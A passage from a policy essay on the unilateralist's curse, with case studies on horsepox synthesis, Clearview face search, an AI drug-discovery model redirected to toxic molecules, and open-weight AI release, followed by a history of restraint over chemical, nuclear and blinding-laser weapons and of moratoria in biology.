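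It is simpler for actors to keep their own opinions and let somebody else decide. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting only the tallest person in the group decide, cuts the risk of a wrongful release back to one actor's 16 per cent. If five actors instead vote on the release worth −1, a majority wrongly approves it only 3 per cent of the time. If they cannot hold a vote, each can imagine one and release only if most of the others would probably agree. Laws and professional rules can also stop people acting alone, but national laws may just move the problem to the level of countries, where the most permissive one decides.

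### Where the model can mislead

Actors often share errors because they trained in the same places and read the same papers. If half the variance in their errors comes from a common source, at least one of ten actors releases the harmful thing 54 per cent of the time instead of 82. The curse is weaker, but voting also works less well. A majority vote among five actors approves the release 11 per cent of the time instead of 3. A reader's comment under *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an essay critical of the idea, gives an extreme case. If 90 per cent of people take their opinion from one guru, their agreement counts as one judgement, and agreement among the others, who follow many different gurus, may be better evidence.

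Actors may also want different things. In the model, they all estimate the same number, but two governments might agree exactly on what cooling the planet would do and still want different climates. Neither is making an error the other could correct, so they need to bargain.

An actor can also exploit others' deference. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five nations that could each alter the climate, one of which wants a vote but intends to go ahead whatever the result. That nation could help stop the other four, but they could not stop it. A vote among those able to act may also be skewed toward acting, because people who thought the technology a bad idea may never have acquired the ability to use it.

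Insiders can also have a common interest in silence. Daniel Ellsberg, the RAND analyst who had worried about the missile gap, later gave the press the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Most colleagues with access to the papers would presumably have voted against the leak, but another of the essay's readers observed that most of them had been involved in what the papers revealed. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the imagined vote could include outsiders, many of whom might have supported the leak. That seems right, but it gives a lot of power to whoever chooses the voters.

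The essay's main objection is that, historically, people who acted alone have mostly done good, with Harriet Tubman and Oskar Schindler among its examples, and that fear and loyalty already make people conform too much. Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record may not favour their principle, though they suspect that people remember the successes better than the failures. Tubman and Schindler are also poor guides to releasing a weapon, because they broke the law to rescue particular people and a mistake by either would not have endangered the world. The essay accepts that weapons technology needs special caution, but it treats well-meaning individuals as a minor part of that danger.

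In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) argues that institutions often keep the curse under control. For example, a chemist who overrates a promising drug does little damage, because later trials are designed to find its side effects. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most when there is a small chance of enormous harm, regulation is poor, or the technology is new, and he expected future AI to fit all three.

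### When any one actor can block

The same arithmetic also applies when a step needs everyone's consent. Suppose a project is worth +1 and any of ten actors can block it. If each has a 16 per cent chance of misjudging it as harmful, there is an 82 per cent chance that at least one will block it. In a Norse myth that Bostrom and colleagues retell, the god Baldr could leave the underworld only if everything in the world wept for him, and one giantess refused. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have a similar power, though their vetoes often reflect national interest more than mistaken judgement.

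A group can't solve the unilateralist's curse by giving every member a veto, because it would then block too much good work. A simple majority guards equally against releasing something harmful and withholding something good. If the group can reverse a refusal but not a release, it has a reason to require more than a simple majority for release.

### Horsepox

By the summer of 2016 the virologist David Evans and his team at the University of Alberta had synthesised horsepox virus for Tonix Pharmaceuticals, a company that hoped to sell it as a safer smallpox vaccine. Horsepox does not make people ill but is closely related to the smallpox virus, which killed an estimated 300 million people in the twentieth century before a worldwide vaccination campaign eradicated it. Critics feared that the work would make smallpox easier to recreate.

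*Horsepox synthesis* (Lewis, 2018) asked whether this was a case of the unilateralist's curse. In a passage quoted in *How do we control dangerous biological research?* (Lentzos, 2018), Lewis imagines 100 scientists deciding separately, and in good faith, whether to make the virus. If each has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly going ahead, the chance that at least one does is 63 per cent.

Far fewer than 100 scientists may have been able to synthesize horsepox. In *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research*, Noyce and Evans (2018) defended their experiment partly on the ground that few people have the advanced training and facilities such work requires. DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall likewise concluded, in *Biosecurity implications for the synthesis of horsepox, an orthopoxvirus*, that the work would remain difficult even after publication. If they are right,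 both the curse and the danger of misuse were smaller than Lewis's example suggests. But Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist who advised the World Health Organization (WHO) on smallpox, said that the paper describing the experiment contained things he would not have known how to do.

The project also had a commercial motive alongside the common good. According to NPR's *Did Pox Virus Research Put Potential Profits Ahead of Public Safety?* (2018), an approved vaccine could have earned Tonix a government voucher worth perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars. Evans, a consultant to the company, said he would gain nothing from sales of the vaccine. NPR also found that an American government laboratory had a natural sample of horsepox. Evans knew the laboratory would have supplied the virus for research, but he worried that forgotten restrictions on the sample might prevent Tonix from selling a vaccine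 based on it. The head of Tonix had not known the sample was available, and said he would not have wanted the synthesis if he had known. A wider discussion beforehand might have made the experiment unnecessary.

Evans's university approved the experiment, and he had told a WHO working group in 2015 that he was discussing a contract of this kind. But the WHO committee that oversees smallpox research, of which he was a member, learned about the synthesis only at a meeting in November 2016, after it had succeeded. Endy, who was there, called the synthesis "a unilateral act". Lentzos points out that American rules on dangerous research would not have required a security review, because horsepox was not on the list of covered organisms and the money was private.

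Publishing the paper fits the model better than running the experiment does, because many journals could have printed it and only one had to agree. Two journals rejected it, at least one of them mentioning the security risk, before PLOS ONE published it in January 2018. PLOS ONE's review committee of about seven people discussed the paper by email for a couple of weeks and consulted no outside security experts. Everyone who gave an opinion was in favour. The chairman, a poxvirus expert, knew Evans well and remarked that nearly everyone in the field knows everyone else. A committee so close to the work may share the researchers' blind spots, in which case its agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among seven independent reviewers.

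Evans told NPR that "someone had to bite the bullet and do this", and he and Noyce wrote that all attempts to oppose technological advances "have failed over centuries". This argument is the predictive form of the technological imperative, and it is no better supported here than elsewhere. A related argument is that the experiment was useful because it showed that the synthesis was possible. *Horsepox and the need for a new norm* (Inglesby, 2018) objects that scientists could use the same reasoning to justify creating any number of new dangers.

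The promised benefit has been slow to arrive. Koblentz (2018), in *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales*, argued that safer smallpox vaccines already existed and that the United States, the only market large enough to justify another, did not want to pay for one. Tonix Pharmaceuticals now describes the vaccine as protection against mpox as well (*TNX-801*), but it had not begun human trials as of August 2026. According to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, the experiment did have one useful effect: it made American officials and companies that sell synthetic DNA consider stricter screening of orders.

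It also seems to have made the next step easier. In January 2020 Tonix announced that it had synthesised another relative of the smallpox virus. Koblentz (2020) noted in *A biotech firm made a smallpox-like virus on purpose* that almost nobody reacted.

Lentzos wants funders, scientists and publishers to prove that risky research is not dangerous before it goes ahead. Taken literally, this would produce the opposite error, blocking much useful biology that nobody can prove is harmless. Her other proposal, that a varied group should decide instead of the researcher, addresses the curse more directly.

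### Face search

Facebook and Google both withheld tools for identifying strangers from photographs, according to KUNC's *Why Silicon Valley hasn't released face search engines* (2023). New Statesman reports that Amazon also refrained from releasing the technology. Kashmir Hill, the journalist who investigated Clearview AI, said in Harvard Gazette's *How facial recognition app poses threat to privacy, civil liberties* (2023) that technology companies "had all agreed" nobody should build such an app.

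Clearview built a facial recognition tool anyway, using photographs of millions of people that it had copied from the internet, and sold it to the police. *Your Face Is Not Your Own* (Hill, 2021) describes the founders as nervous about how people would react, and when the public found out in 2020, the reaction was fierce. Companies including Google and Facebook sent letters demanding that Clearview stop.

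Several companies had declined to release such a tool before one did, as the model predicts. But Clearview's founders may not have made an error of judgement. A scandal that would have badly damaged Google did much less harm to an unknown start-up, which stood to gain a business. The founders could also cite real benefits, since the police used the tool to find sex abusers and to identify people who stormed the US Capitol in January 2021. Someone who values those arrests more than anonymity in public might release the tool even with perfect information.

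Advising actors to distrust their own optimism does little when their interests and values differ. A law could do more, but Hill said in 2023 that the United States had no federal law addressing what Clearview had done. Legislators can still act because Clearview sells searches rather than giving away its software and photographs.

### A list of toxic molecules

In 2021 a Swiss government laboratory asked Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company that uses AI to look for medicines, to give a talk on how somebody could misuse its methods. The staff, who had never thought about this, redirected one of their drug-discovery models towards toxic molecules. In under six hours it proposed about 40,000, including some known chemical weapons. In Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, Fabio Urbina, who worked on the project, said the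 work "wasn't any different from something we had done before". Nobody made or tested the molecules. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* notes that the experiment showed how easily somebody could redirect such a model, but not whether the new molecules would be as toxic as predicted.

Urbina and three colleagues, including Lentzos, published the result in 2022 but withheld the list and the details of their method. Ekins recounts in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* that the Swiss laboratory reviewed the paper before the team submitted it, and that the journal's editor and reviewers then removed more. This process was much closer to the remedies that Bostrom and colleagues propose than the horsepox publication was, because more people outside the project had a chance to object and the team could publish the warning without the information that would help an attacker.

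The warning carried some risk, since people with bad intentions could learn from it that this was easy. But other companies had similar software, much of it freely available, and any of them might have noticed the same possibility. Secrecy would have worked only as long as all of them kept quiet, while a warning gave governments time to respond. Officials from the White House and several security agencies contacted the company afterwards. Sean Ekins, its chief executive, still later asked whether the warning should have been published at all.

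### Open weights

If a company sells access to an AI model and finds that criminals are using it, the company can block them, add safeguards or withdraw the model. A developer that has published the model's weights can't do this with copies of the model that people have already downloaded, and anyone with a copy can retrain it to remove the safeguards.

The curse also applies to a single developer over time, because it can reconsider a decision to wait but cannot reverse publication. If it made an independent estimate every year for ten years, it would have the same 82 per cent chance of a wrongful release as ten developers deciding once. The real chance would be lower because its judgements in successive years are related, but it would still have to decide against publishing every year.

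The strongest case for publishing model weights starts from the worry that deference can be exploited. If a few companies hold all the best weights, they decide who may use the most capable AI and at what price, and everyone else has to rely on their account of its dangers. Published weights let independent researchers examine a model closely and give defenders the same tool as attackers. A hospital can run a published model without sending patients' records to another company, and a small firm can build on one without fear that the supplier will cut it off. Most models are also not capable enough to do catastrophic harm, so a general rule against publication would block much good work while adding very little safety.

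This case is very strong for a model no more capable than those already public, but much weaker for the first model with a new and dangerous ability, such as giving substantial help to someone making a biological weapon. Equal access does not always favour the defender. A software company can use a model to find and repair its own flaws before criminals exploit them, but making and distributing a vaccine takes far longer than downloading a model.

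At the end of 2026, the companies with the most capable models mostly sell access and keep the weights private. The best open-weight models come from Chinese developers and are some months behind. So, as expected under the unilateralist's curse, the capable developer most willing to release largely determines when an ability becomes available to everyone. Restraint by the leading companies delays this by months. That may be enough time to repair vulnerable software, if someone does the work, but it is probably not enough to prepare for a new disease.

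Imagining a vote among developers would be of little help in deciding whether to publish a model's weights. Companies that keep their weights private make money by selling access, and those that publish may hope to win users from better-known rivals, so neither choice is strong evidence about whether publishing is safe. To correct for the curse, a developer would do better to consult people who gain nothing from either answer. It could also sell access first and publish the weights only if several months of use revealed no serious problem, a form of the staged release that OpenAI tried in 2019 with its language model GPT-2. If the model proved safe, the public would only have waited a few months longer for the weights. But monitored use would not reveal everything that people could do with an altered copy, and the next developer to reach the same ability could still publish without waiting.

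## Norm, taboo and interest: states that gave up nuclear and chemical weapons

A developer that withholds an AI model cannot make the next developer do the same. Governments faced the same problem with poison gas and atomic bombs, yet many held back, some for decades and with large stocks ready to use. The weapons worked, so technical failure does not explain their restraint. The usual explanations are interest, norm and taboo, which differ most over what a government will do when it would gain from breaking the rule.

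A government that holds back out of interest expects to be worse off if it goes ahead, perhaps because the enemy would retaliate or another weapon would work better. A norm is a shared expectation about how states should behave, which other states back with disapproval and sometimes punishment. It gives governments a reason to comply, but a large enough gain can outweigh that reason. A taboo is a norm so strong that officials hardly consider breaking it, even when they would gain from it.

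| Restraint rests on | If breaking the rule would pay, the government | Its records should show |
|---|---|---|
| Interest | breaks it | a calculation of military gain and loss |
| A norm | breaks it only for a large gain, and hides or excuses it | a calculation that includes shame and the reaction of allies |
| A taboo | keeps it | little or no discussion of the option |

Norms, taboos and interests often favor the same decision. They also overlap, because a leader who fears losing allies over a weapon is weighing an interest that exists only because the allies hold the norm. The best tests of their separate effects are cases in which a government stood to gain from a weapon and had little to fear from its enemy.

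### Gas in the Second World War

German troops released chlorine at Ypres in April 1915, and gas killed about 90,000 people before the war ended. In the Geneva Protocol of 1925, governments agreed not to use chemical or biological weapons, but they could still make and store them, and many reserved the right to retaliate. When war began again in 1939, most people expected gas attacks, and Britain had already handed out tens of millions of masks. During the war, Germany made about 12,000 tonnes of tabun, a nerve agent that its enemies did not have. Yet no army used gas on a large scale on the battlefields of Europe. This restraint was limited, since Japan used gas in China, which could not reply in kind, and the Nazis murdered millions of people in gas chambers.

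Fear of retaliation explains much of the restraint in using chemical weapons in Europe during the Second World War. In 1943 Otto Ambros, a chemist who worked on the German nerve agents, told Hitler that the Allies could probably make them too. The Allies had no nerve agents, but this mistaken assessment helped to deter Germany from using its own. In July 1944 Winston Churchill asked his military chiefs to study drenching German cities with gas, and called it absurd to consider morality in the matter. They advised against it because Germany would retaliate with gas and the attack would not be decisive, and he reluctantly accepted their advice.

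The Committee on Chemical, Biological, and Radiological Warfare (1950), an American panel that advised the defence secretary, came to a similar view in June 1950, five months after Truman approved the hydrogen bomb. It heard many explanations of why nobody had used gas and concluded that the reasons were military rather than moral. It saw no useful moral distinction between one weapon and another. It wanted the United States to give up its policy of using gas only in retaliation and to build a plant that could make 750 tons of nerve agent a month.

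Price and Tannenwald, in *Norms and Deterrence*, doubt that interest alone explains restraint. American troops did not use gas against Japanese soldiers in the caves and tunnels of the Pacific islands, where it would have been very effective and Japan could hardly have retaliated. Armed forces repeatedly judged gas useful, so they did not hold back simply because it was a poor weapon. Their best argument is that deterrence itself needs explaining, because fear of retaliation stopped both sides from using gas but did not stop them from burning each other's cities or sinking merchant ships. They argue that politicians had already defined using gas as something a decent state does not do, so armies never made it part of their ordinary planning and were not ready to use it when war came.

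The 1950 committee disagreed with this view but supplied good evidence for it. It complained that the policy of "use in retaliation only" had left the United States unable to retaliate, because officials disliked spending money on weapons with a prohibitive label. A general who rejects gas because the army is unprepared is giving a military reason, but the army may be unprepared because people thought gas was wrong. In that case, restraint would have made the weapon worse, as it apparently did with nuclear power.

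The Pacific case does not amount to a taboo, though. President Roosevelt had publicly ruled out using gas first, but American planners studied it again in 1945 as a way to reduce losses in an invasion of Japan. The norm against gas seems to have made leaders hesitate, but it took fear of retaliation as well to keep them from using gas.

### A rule that grew from an unimportant promise

At a conference in The Hague in 1899, governments banned shells that spread asphyxiating gas. Nobody had developed such a shell, and Price and Tannenwald think the delegates agreed largely because they expected the ban to matter little. In 1915, Germany violated the spirit of the ban by releasing chlorine gas from cylinders instead of shells.

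After the First World War, the chemical industry and the army's gas specialists in Britain and America exaggerated the danger of gas, hoping to win tariffs and keep their departments open. This frightened people so much that governments returned to the idea of a ban. At the Washington Naval Conference of 1921 and 1922, a subcommittee of experts unanimously recommended treating gas like any other weapon, but the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, pushed through an absolute ban. The other delegates accepted it partly because it seemed only to repeat what governments had promised before. The Washington treaty never came into force, but diplomats based the Geneva Protocol on its gas clause. Without the promise of 1899, the later ones would have been much harder to get.

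One sign that the norm against chemical weapons grew stronger is the change in how governments defended breaking it. In 1915 Germany argued that gas was no crueller than blowing soldiers to pieces, and an American senator said much the same when he opposed the Geneva Protocol. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, and Iraq used it against Iran in the 1980s, but neither claimed that gas was humane. Iraq admitted nothing until the last year of the war, then said it supported the general rule but had a right to defend itself. Such concealment and pleading of special circumstances are what one would expect under a norm.

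The norm also protected some people better than others. Italy argued that Ethiopia was not a civilised nation, and many Europeans thought that the rules of European war did not apply in the colonies. Price and Tannenwald believe this helps explain why Italy's use of gas in Ethiopia did not lead to gas warfare in Europe a few years later.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

Other governments did little about Iraq's gas attacks at the time. *Taboo or Not Taboo* (2013), a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, argues that the real response came later, in the Chemical Weapons Convention. The convention, signed in 1993 and in force since 1997, bans making and keeping chemical weapons as well as using them. Members must declare their stocks and destroy them in front of inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), who also visit ordinary chemical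 factories. The treaty on biological weapons has no such inspectors. Any member can also demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site in another country, though none did so in the convention's first 25 years.

TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague* puts the number of states that belong to the OPCW at 193. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan do not belong. Members declared more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, and the United States destroyed the last of them in July 2023. Self-interest made this easier, because the Cold War had ended, modern armies had better weapons, and the old shells were leaking and expensive to guard. The destruction is therefore weak evidence of how states behave when a weapon is worth having, but it does show that inspectors can confirm disarmament when governments want to disarm.

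Syria's government did not want to give up its chemical weapons. In August 2013 its forces fired rockets filled with sarin into Ghouta, a group of suburbs near Damascus, and killed about 1,400 people by the American count. Under threat of American air strikes, President Bashar al-Assad joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and gave up a declared stock of about 1,300 tonnes. Homeland Security Newswire's *Chemical Security Is National Security* recounts that Assad went on using chemical weapons even after inspectors had verified the destruction of that stock. Rebels overthrew him in December 2024, and in May 2026 inspectors confirmed the discovery of dozens of munitions that his government had hidden. According to the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria’s Chemical Weapons*, more than 100 sites may have been involved in the weapons programme besides the 26 that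 Syria declared.

Gas gave Assad a cheap way to drive people out of rebel-held areas. The norm against chemical weapons did not deter him because the punishment for breaking it was too weak. The United States fired missiles at Syria over gas attacks in 2017 and again, with Britain and France, in 2018, but the strikes were too small to affect the war.

In March 2018 Russian agents used Novichok, a Soviet-designed nerve agent, to poison the former spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. Both survived, but Dawn Sturgess died that July after her partner found a discarded perfume bottle containing the poison and gave it to her. Russia denied responsibility. More than 20 countries expelled Russian officials. In 2019 the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention added Novichok agents to its list of the most tightly controlled chemicals, the first change to that list.

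A breach does most damage to a norm when other states treat it as normal. By that standard, the norm against chemical weapons has survived the attacks in Syria and Salisbury, though not comfortably. Duck of Minerva observed in 2013 that few governments were waiting to copy Assad. Governments that have used chemical weapons since then have nearly always denied it. Carnegie Council's *The Rise and Fall and Rise of Chemical Weapons* is more pessimistic, noting that someone has used them in almost every decade since their invention and that attacks have recently increased. Both views can be right, because a few governments can carry out many attacks while the rest follow the norm.

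Tear gas may be a greater threat to the norm than assassination. Under the convention, police may use it but soldiers may not use it as a weapon, and Britain and Ukraine accuse Russia of regularly doing so at the front. In November 2026, in the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, British diplomats said that the norm was under more pressure than at any time since governments signed the convention. Assassins who hide their use of poison still acknowledge that it is forbidden, but an army that regularly fires tear gas may lead other armies to see some chemicals as acceptable in war. That would weaken the norm, which was useful largely because it allowed no exceptions.

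The OPCW's members did punish Russia in a small way that month. They refused it a council seat for the fourth time running, giving it 46 votes against 117 for Poland and 111 for Estonia, according to UA.News' *Russia lost the election to the OPCW's governing body*. They have been less willing to pay for enforcement. Homeland Security Newswire reports that the OPCW is running out of money because members, above all the United States, pay their dues late, and that it may have to cut back its work in Syria.

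### States that stopped short of the bomb

Matthijs Maas's figure of about 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes covers those "undertaken or considered", in the words of Verfassungsblog, so it includes some that were only considered. The political scientists Sonali Singh and Christopher Way use three thresholds. A state explores when its leaders authorise a serious look at the option, pursues when it takes a further step such as a cabinet decision or building equipment that only a weapon needs, and acquires when it has a working bomb. A broad count treats a government that asked a few physicists for a study and then lost interest as having abandoned a programme, as it does a government that built bombs and dismantled them.

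States often stop pursuing nuclear weapons before they have them, but hardly ever give them up afterwards. Nine states have nuclear weapons today. On Maas's figures, another 22 to 29 considered or began a programme but do not have them today, roughly three quarters of the total. (Iran, whose intentions remain in dispute, may not belong among the states that stopped.) Of the ten states that have built nuclear weapons, only South Africa has given them up. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan returned the warheads that the Soviet Union had left on their soil, but they had not built them and never had full control over them.

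**Sweden** came close to building nuclear weapons. It was neutral, lay near the Soviet Union, had its own uranium and planned reactors that could produce plutonium as well as power. Its defence research institute began studying atomic weapons in 1945, and in 1954 the head of the armed forces publicly called for a Swedish bomb. Planners later had in mind about 100 small weapons to use against an invading army as it landed. The prime minister, Tage Erlander, at first leaned towards the idea, but the governing Social Democrats were split and their women's federation firmly opposed it. From the late 1950s the government put off the decision and allowed only "protection research", which was officially meant for defence against nuclear attack but included a good deal of work on weapon design.

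While the politicians waited, the case for the bomb weakened. Officers realised the bomb would take money from the new fighter aircraft they wanted. The United States offered cheap reactor fuel on condition that Sweden used it peacefully, and many Swedish officials privately expected American help in a war. In 1957 somewhat more Swedes favoured a bomb than opposed it, but by the mid-1960s a large majority opposed it. In 1968 Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which all but five members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons.

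National interest explains Sweden's final decision to give up nuclear weapons well enough. It doesn't explain as well why Sweden didn't start building them in 1958, when the armed forces wanted them and the alternatives looked worse. Moral opponents inside the governing party probably delayed the decision for the ten years in which Sweden's interests changed, and they could do so without winning the argument that the bomb was wrong.

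By 1989 **South Africa**'s white minority government had built six nuclear bombs, of the same simple type as the Hiroshima bomb, and had parts for a seventh. If Soviet-backed forces threatened the country, it planned to reveal or test a bomb to frighten Western governments into helping. It did not plan to use the bombs in battle. F. W. de Klerk, who became president in September 1989, soon ordered an end to the programme. Engineers had taken the bombs apart by the time South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. De Klerk told parliament about them in March 1993, and international inspectors then checked the records and the uranium.

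By then the weapons had lost most of their purpose. Cuban troops were leaving neighbouring Angola, the Soviet Union was in decline, and de Klerk wanted to end South Africa's isolation. Critics suspect that white leaders also didn't want to leave nuclear weapons to the black majority government they saw coming. These were all matters of interest, but the wish to end isolation depended on a norm. Giving up the bomb could help South Africa gain acceptance only because other states had come to treat not having it as a mark of respectability.

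North Korea's government had little respectability to lose by building nuclear weapons. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, withdrew in 2003 and tested its first bomb in 2006. The government feared an American attack, traded little with the outside world, and could count on China not to let it collapse. Sanctions made the country poorer without threatening its rulers. The political scientist Etel Solingen argues more generally that leaders who depend on foreign trade and investment are more willing to give up nuclear programmes than leaders who benefit from isolation. This fits Sweden, South Africa under de Klerk, and North Korea, though India and Israel have kept their weapons and prospered through trade.

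### Is there a nuclear taboo?

Owning nuclear weapons without using them is also a form of restraint. No government has used one in war since August 1945. Deterrence, the common explanation, does not easily explain the whole period, because Price and Tannenwald point out that for about ten years the United States had a near monopoly and little to fear. It faced crises over Berlin, Korea, Indochina and the islands off Taiwan, believed its conventional forces were weak, and still did not use the bomb. In 1991 American officials effectively ruled out using nuclear weapons against Iraq, which had none, although a small one could have been effective against troops in the desert.

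Tannenwald argues that a taboo had formed against using nuclear weapons. The stigma developed after hydrogen bombs made the scale of destruction impossible to square with older ideas of proportion. Hiroshima did not directly create it, since most Americans approved of the bombing at the time and the firestorms in Tokyo had done more damage. Presidents felt public opposition to using nuclear weapons, and came to see the United States as a country that does not use them. As further evidence that the stigma did not depend only on the number of deaths, Price and Tannenwald note that it covers even small nuclear weapons, and that plans to use nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes also failed.

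Scholars who credit a taboo with preventing the use of nuclear weapons concede that chance, a shortage of bombs, doubts about their military effect and the opinion of allies also mattered. President Eisenhower considered using nuclear weapons, which suggests that no taboo, in the strict sense, existed in the 1950s. The political scientist T. V. Paul instead calls non-use a tradition, which leaders keep up because breaking it would harm their reputation and set a precedent. On that account, a president might well break the tradition if the benefit were great enough.

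Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013), in *Atomic Aversion*, tested whether the American public holds a nuclear taboo. Respondents read a mock news story in which al-Qaeda was building a nuclear weapon at a remote site in Syria, and chose between a conventional and a nuclear strike that would kill about the same number of civilians. Different groups read different estimates of how likely the conventional strike was to succeed. About 19 per cent of respondents preferred the nuclear strike when both had a 90 per cent chance of destroying the site. That share rose to about 39 per cent when the conventional strike's chance was 70 per cent, and to about 51 per cent when it was 45 per cent. People with a taboo should not change their minds so readily for a better chance of success. Most of those who opposed the nuclear strike seemed to fear setting a precedent, which is closer to Paul's tradition of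 non-use than to moral horror.

In a later experiment, Sagan and Valentino asked Americans to imagine a war with Iran. The president could invade and lose 20,000 American soldiers, or drop a nuclear bomb on a city and kill 100,000 civilians to force a surrender. More than half preferred the bomb and almost 60 per cent said they would approve of it, as Smetana, Sukin and colleagues recount in *Atomic responsiveness* (2025). Other experiments, described in Lawfare, found that 37 to 54 per cent of people in the United States and India would support nuclear strikes in various situations against targets that had no nuclear weapons, and that they were no less willing when an allied country carried out the strikes.

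Smetana and colleagues put similar questions to people closer to power than the general public. They surveyed 103 British members of parliament and, through an online platform, 420 American and 406 British government employees in policy jobs. Each respondent played a national security adviser after a fictional Iranian nerve-agent attack had killed 4,700 of their country's troops and 6,100 civilians. Some read that 81 per cent of the public supported a nuclear response, and others that 81 per cent opposed it.

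| Likely to advise a nuclear strike on Iran | Public opposed | Public in favour |
|---|---|---|
| American officials | 34% | 57% |
| British officials | 26% | 42% |
| British members of parliament | 19% | 35% |

The difference among members of parliament fell just short of statistical significance, probably because so few took part. Public opinion made less difference when the enemy was North Korea and had used nuclear weapons first. The left column is more troubling for Tannenwald, because even with the public strongly against it, a third of the American officials would probably have recommended breaking the taboo.

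These experiments have a weakness that better samples cannot fix. If a taboo works by keeping people from considering an option, an experimenter who presents that option, with odds of success attached, has already removed much of the taboo. The scenario for officials even included a public threat by their own leader to respond with nuclear weapons. Survey respondents also face no consequences for a wrong answer, and studies of war games have found officials very reluctant to use nuclear weapons. The answers shift easily too. Support drops when respondents first read about the laws of war or a vivid account of what a nuclear blast does to people, and in a real crisis somebody would presumably raise these points. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), which reports experiments run since 2019 on versions of the Iran scenario, concludes that people have no general approach to nuclear weapons and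 that a great deal depends on context.

The experiments show that most people have no aversion that would hold in all circumstances. If a taboo exists, it is among leaders and in the routines of governments, and it could be lost if leaders with different instincts took over. A norm backed by deterrence is enough to explain the record so far.

### Banning blinding lasers before anyone used them

Governments usually ban a weapon only after it has been used in war. In October 1995, governments meeting in Vienna banned laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, before any army had openly used one in battle. The weapons were feasible, since the US Army had been developing a rifle-mounted laser that could damage eyes, and a Chinese company had offered another for sale that year. The Red Cross and the Swedish government had campaigned for a ban, arguing that blinding people permanently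 was cruel and militarily unnecessary. The United States dropped its opposition and the army cancelled its laser. The ban came into force in 1998.

Governments gave up little by banning blinding laser weapons. The ban covers only weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently, so armies could keep lasers for measuring distance, guiding bombs, dazzling people temporarily and disabling sensors. No regiment had trained with blinding lasers, and few jobs depended on them. Governments also had a reason to want the ban, since an enemy with a cheap laser could blind their pilots in an instant.

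An early ban is therefore easier to agree on, but it is untested. The 1899 gas ban also required states to give up little, and it failed in the First World War. No government has yet badly needed blinding lasers, so their absence from battlefields is only weak evidence that the norm against them is strong.

### The nuclear rules in 2026

The rule against using nuclear weapons has lasted better than the agreements to limit them. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Evans (2026), in *The threat of nuclear weapons is greater than ever*, counts more than 12,200 warheads worldwide and finds that every nuclear-armed state is modernising or enlarging its arsenal. Only North Korea has tested a nuclear weapon since India and Pakistan did in 1998, although Mint's *A new age of nuclear proliferation?* reports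 that President Trump threatened in 2025 to resume American tests. A treaty that bans nuclear weapons has 75 members, according to UN News' *‘Nuclear weapons do not make us safer’* (2026), but none of them has nuclear weapons.

Leaders also talk about nuclear use more freely. Russia has repeatedly threatened it since invading Ukraine in 2022. In April 2026, during the war with Iran, Trump threatened to end civilisation there. This alarmed many nuclear experts, though Squassoni (2026) judges the threat empty in *Nuclear costs of the Iran War*. Annahar's *The return of nuclear threats in the Middle East* reports that a White House adviser had raised the possibility of Israel using nuclear weapons, and that Trump replied it never would. A strict taboo would have kept such remarks out of public life. But nobody has acted on them, and Russia has not used nuclear weapons in more than four years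 of war, despite heavy losses.

The norm against acquiring nuclear weapons is probably in more danger, because the interests behind it are changing. Sweden could give up the bomb partly because it trusted the United States to help it. Chatham House's *The Iran war risks triggering a new wave of nuclear proliferation* (2026) warns that American partners such as South Korea may now doubt that help and want their own weapons, and Poland's president has called for independent capabilities. The Jakarta Post's *The nuclear dilemma in the new era* (2026) credits Iran's leader, Ali Khamenei, with keeping the country from building a bomb. He died in the attack of February 2026. Governments deciding whether to build a bomb can see that the United States and Israel attacked Iran, which had none, and that nobody has attacked nuclear-armed North Korea.

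## Moratoria and self-regulation in biology

Treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons restrain governments, but in biology many of the people who need to show restraint are scientists in ordinary laboratories. Scientists have sometimes tried to stop dangerous work themselves by declaring a moratorium, an agreed halt to a kind of work for a set time or until stated conditions are met.

Moratoria differ in what work they stop, who has to stop, what ends the halt and who checks compliance. If the work is defined too narrowly, people can do nearly the same thing under another name, and if it is defined too broadly, harmless research stops as well. If only some researchers have to stop, the others can carry on. A halt with no way to end is a ban, which people who hoped to resume may resist. If nobody checks compliance, dishonest researchers will continue the work that honest ones give up.

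The table covers five attempts at restraint in biology, with separate rows for two American rules on dangerous viruses. Some are permanent bans or norms rather than moratoria in the strict sense.

| | What stops | Who has to stop | What ends it | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons, 1972 | Developing, making and keeping them | Member states | Nothing | Nobody routinely |
| Gene splicing, 1974 | Two kinds of experiment | Scientists everywhere, voluntarily | An international meeting seven months later | Colleagues, informally |
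| Bird flu and similar viruses, 2014 | New funding for work that might make them more dangerous | Researchers with US federal money | New rules for reviewing projects | Funding agencies |
| Dangerous research, 2026 | Seven kinds of change to germs and their hosts | Researchers with US federal money | No end date, but a review at least every four years | Universities, agencies and a review board |
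| Gene-edited babies | Starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo | Anyone in about 70 countries | A change in national law | National authorities |
| Mirror life | Creating an organism from mirror-image molecules | Scientists who agree, and anyone using US federal money | Strong evidence that it would be safe | US funders only |

### Biological weapons: a ban without inspectors

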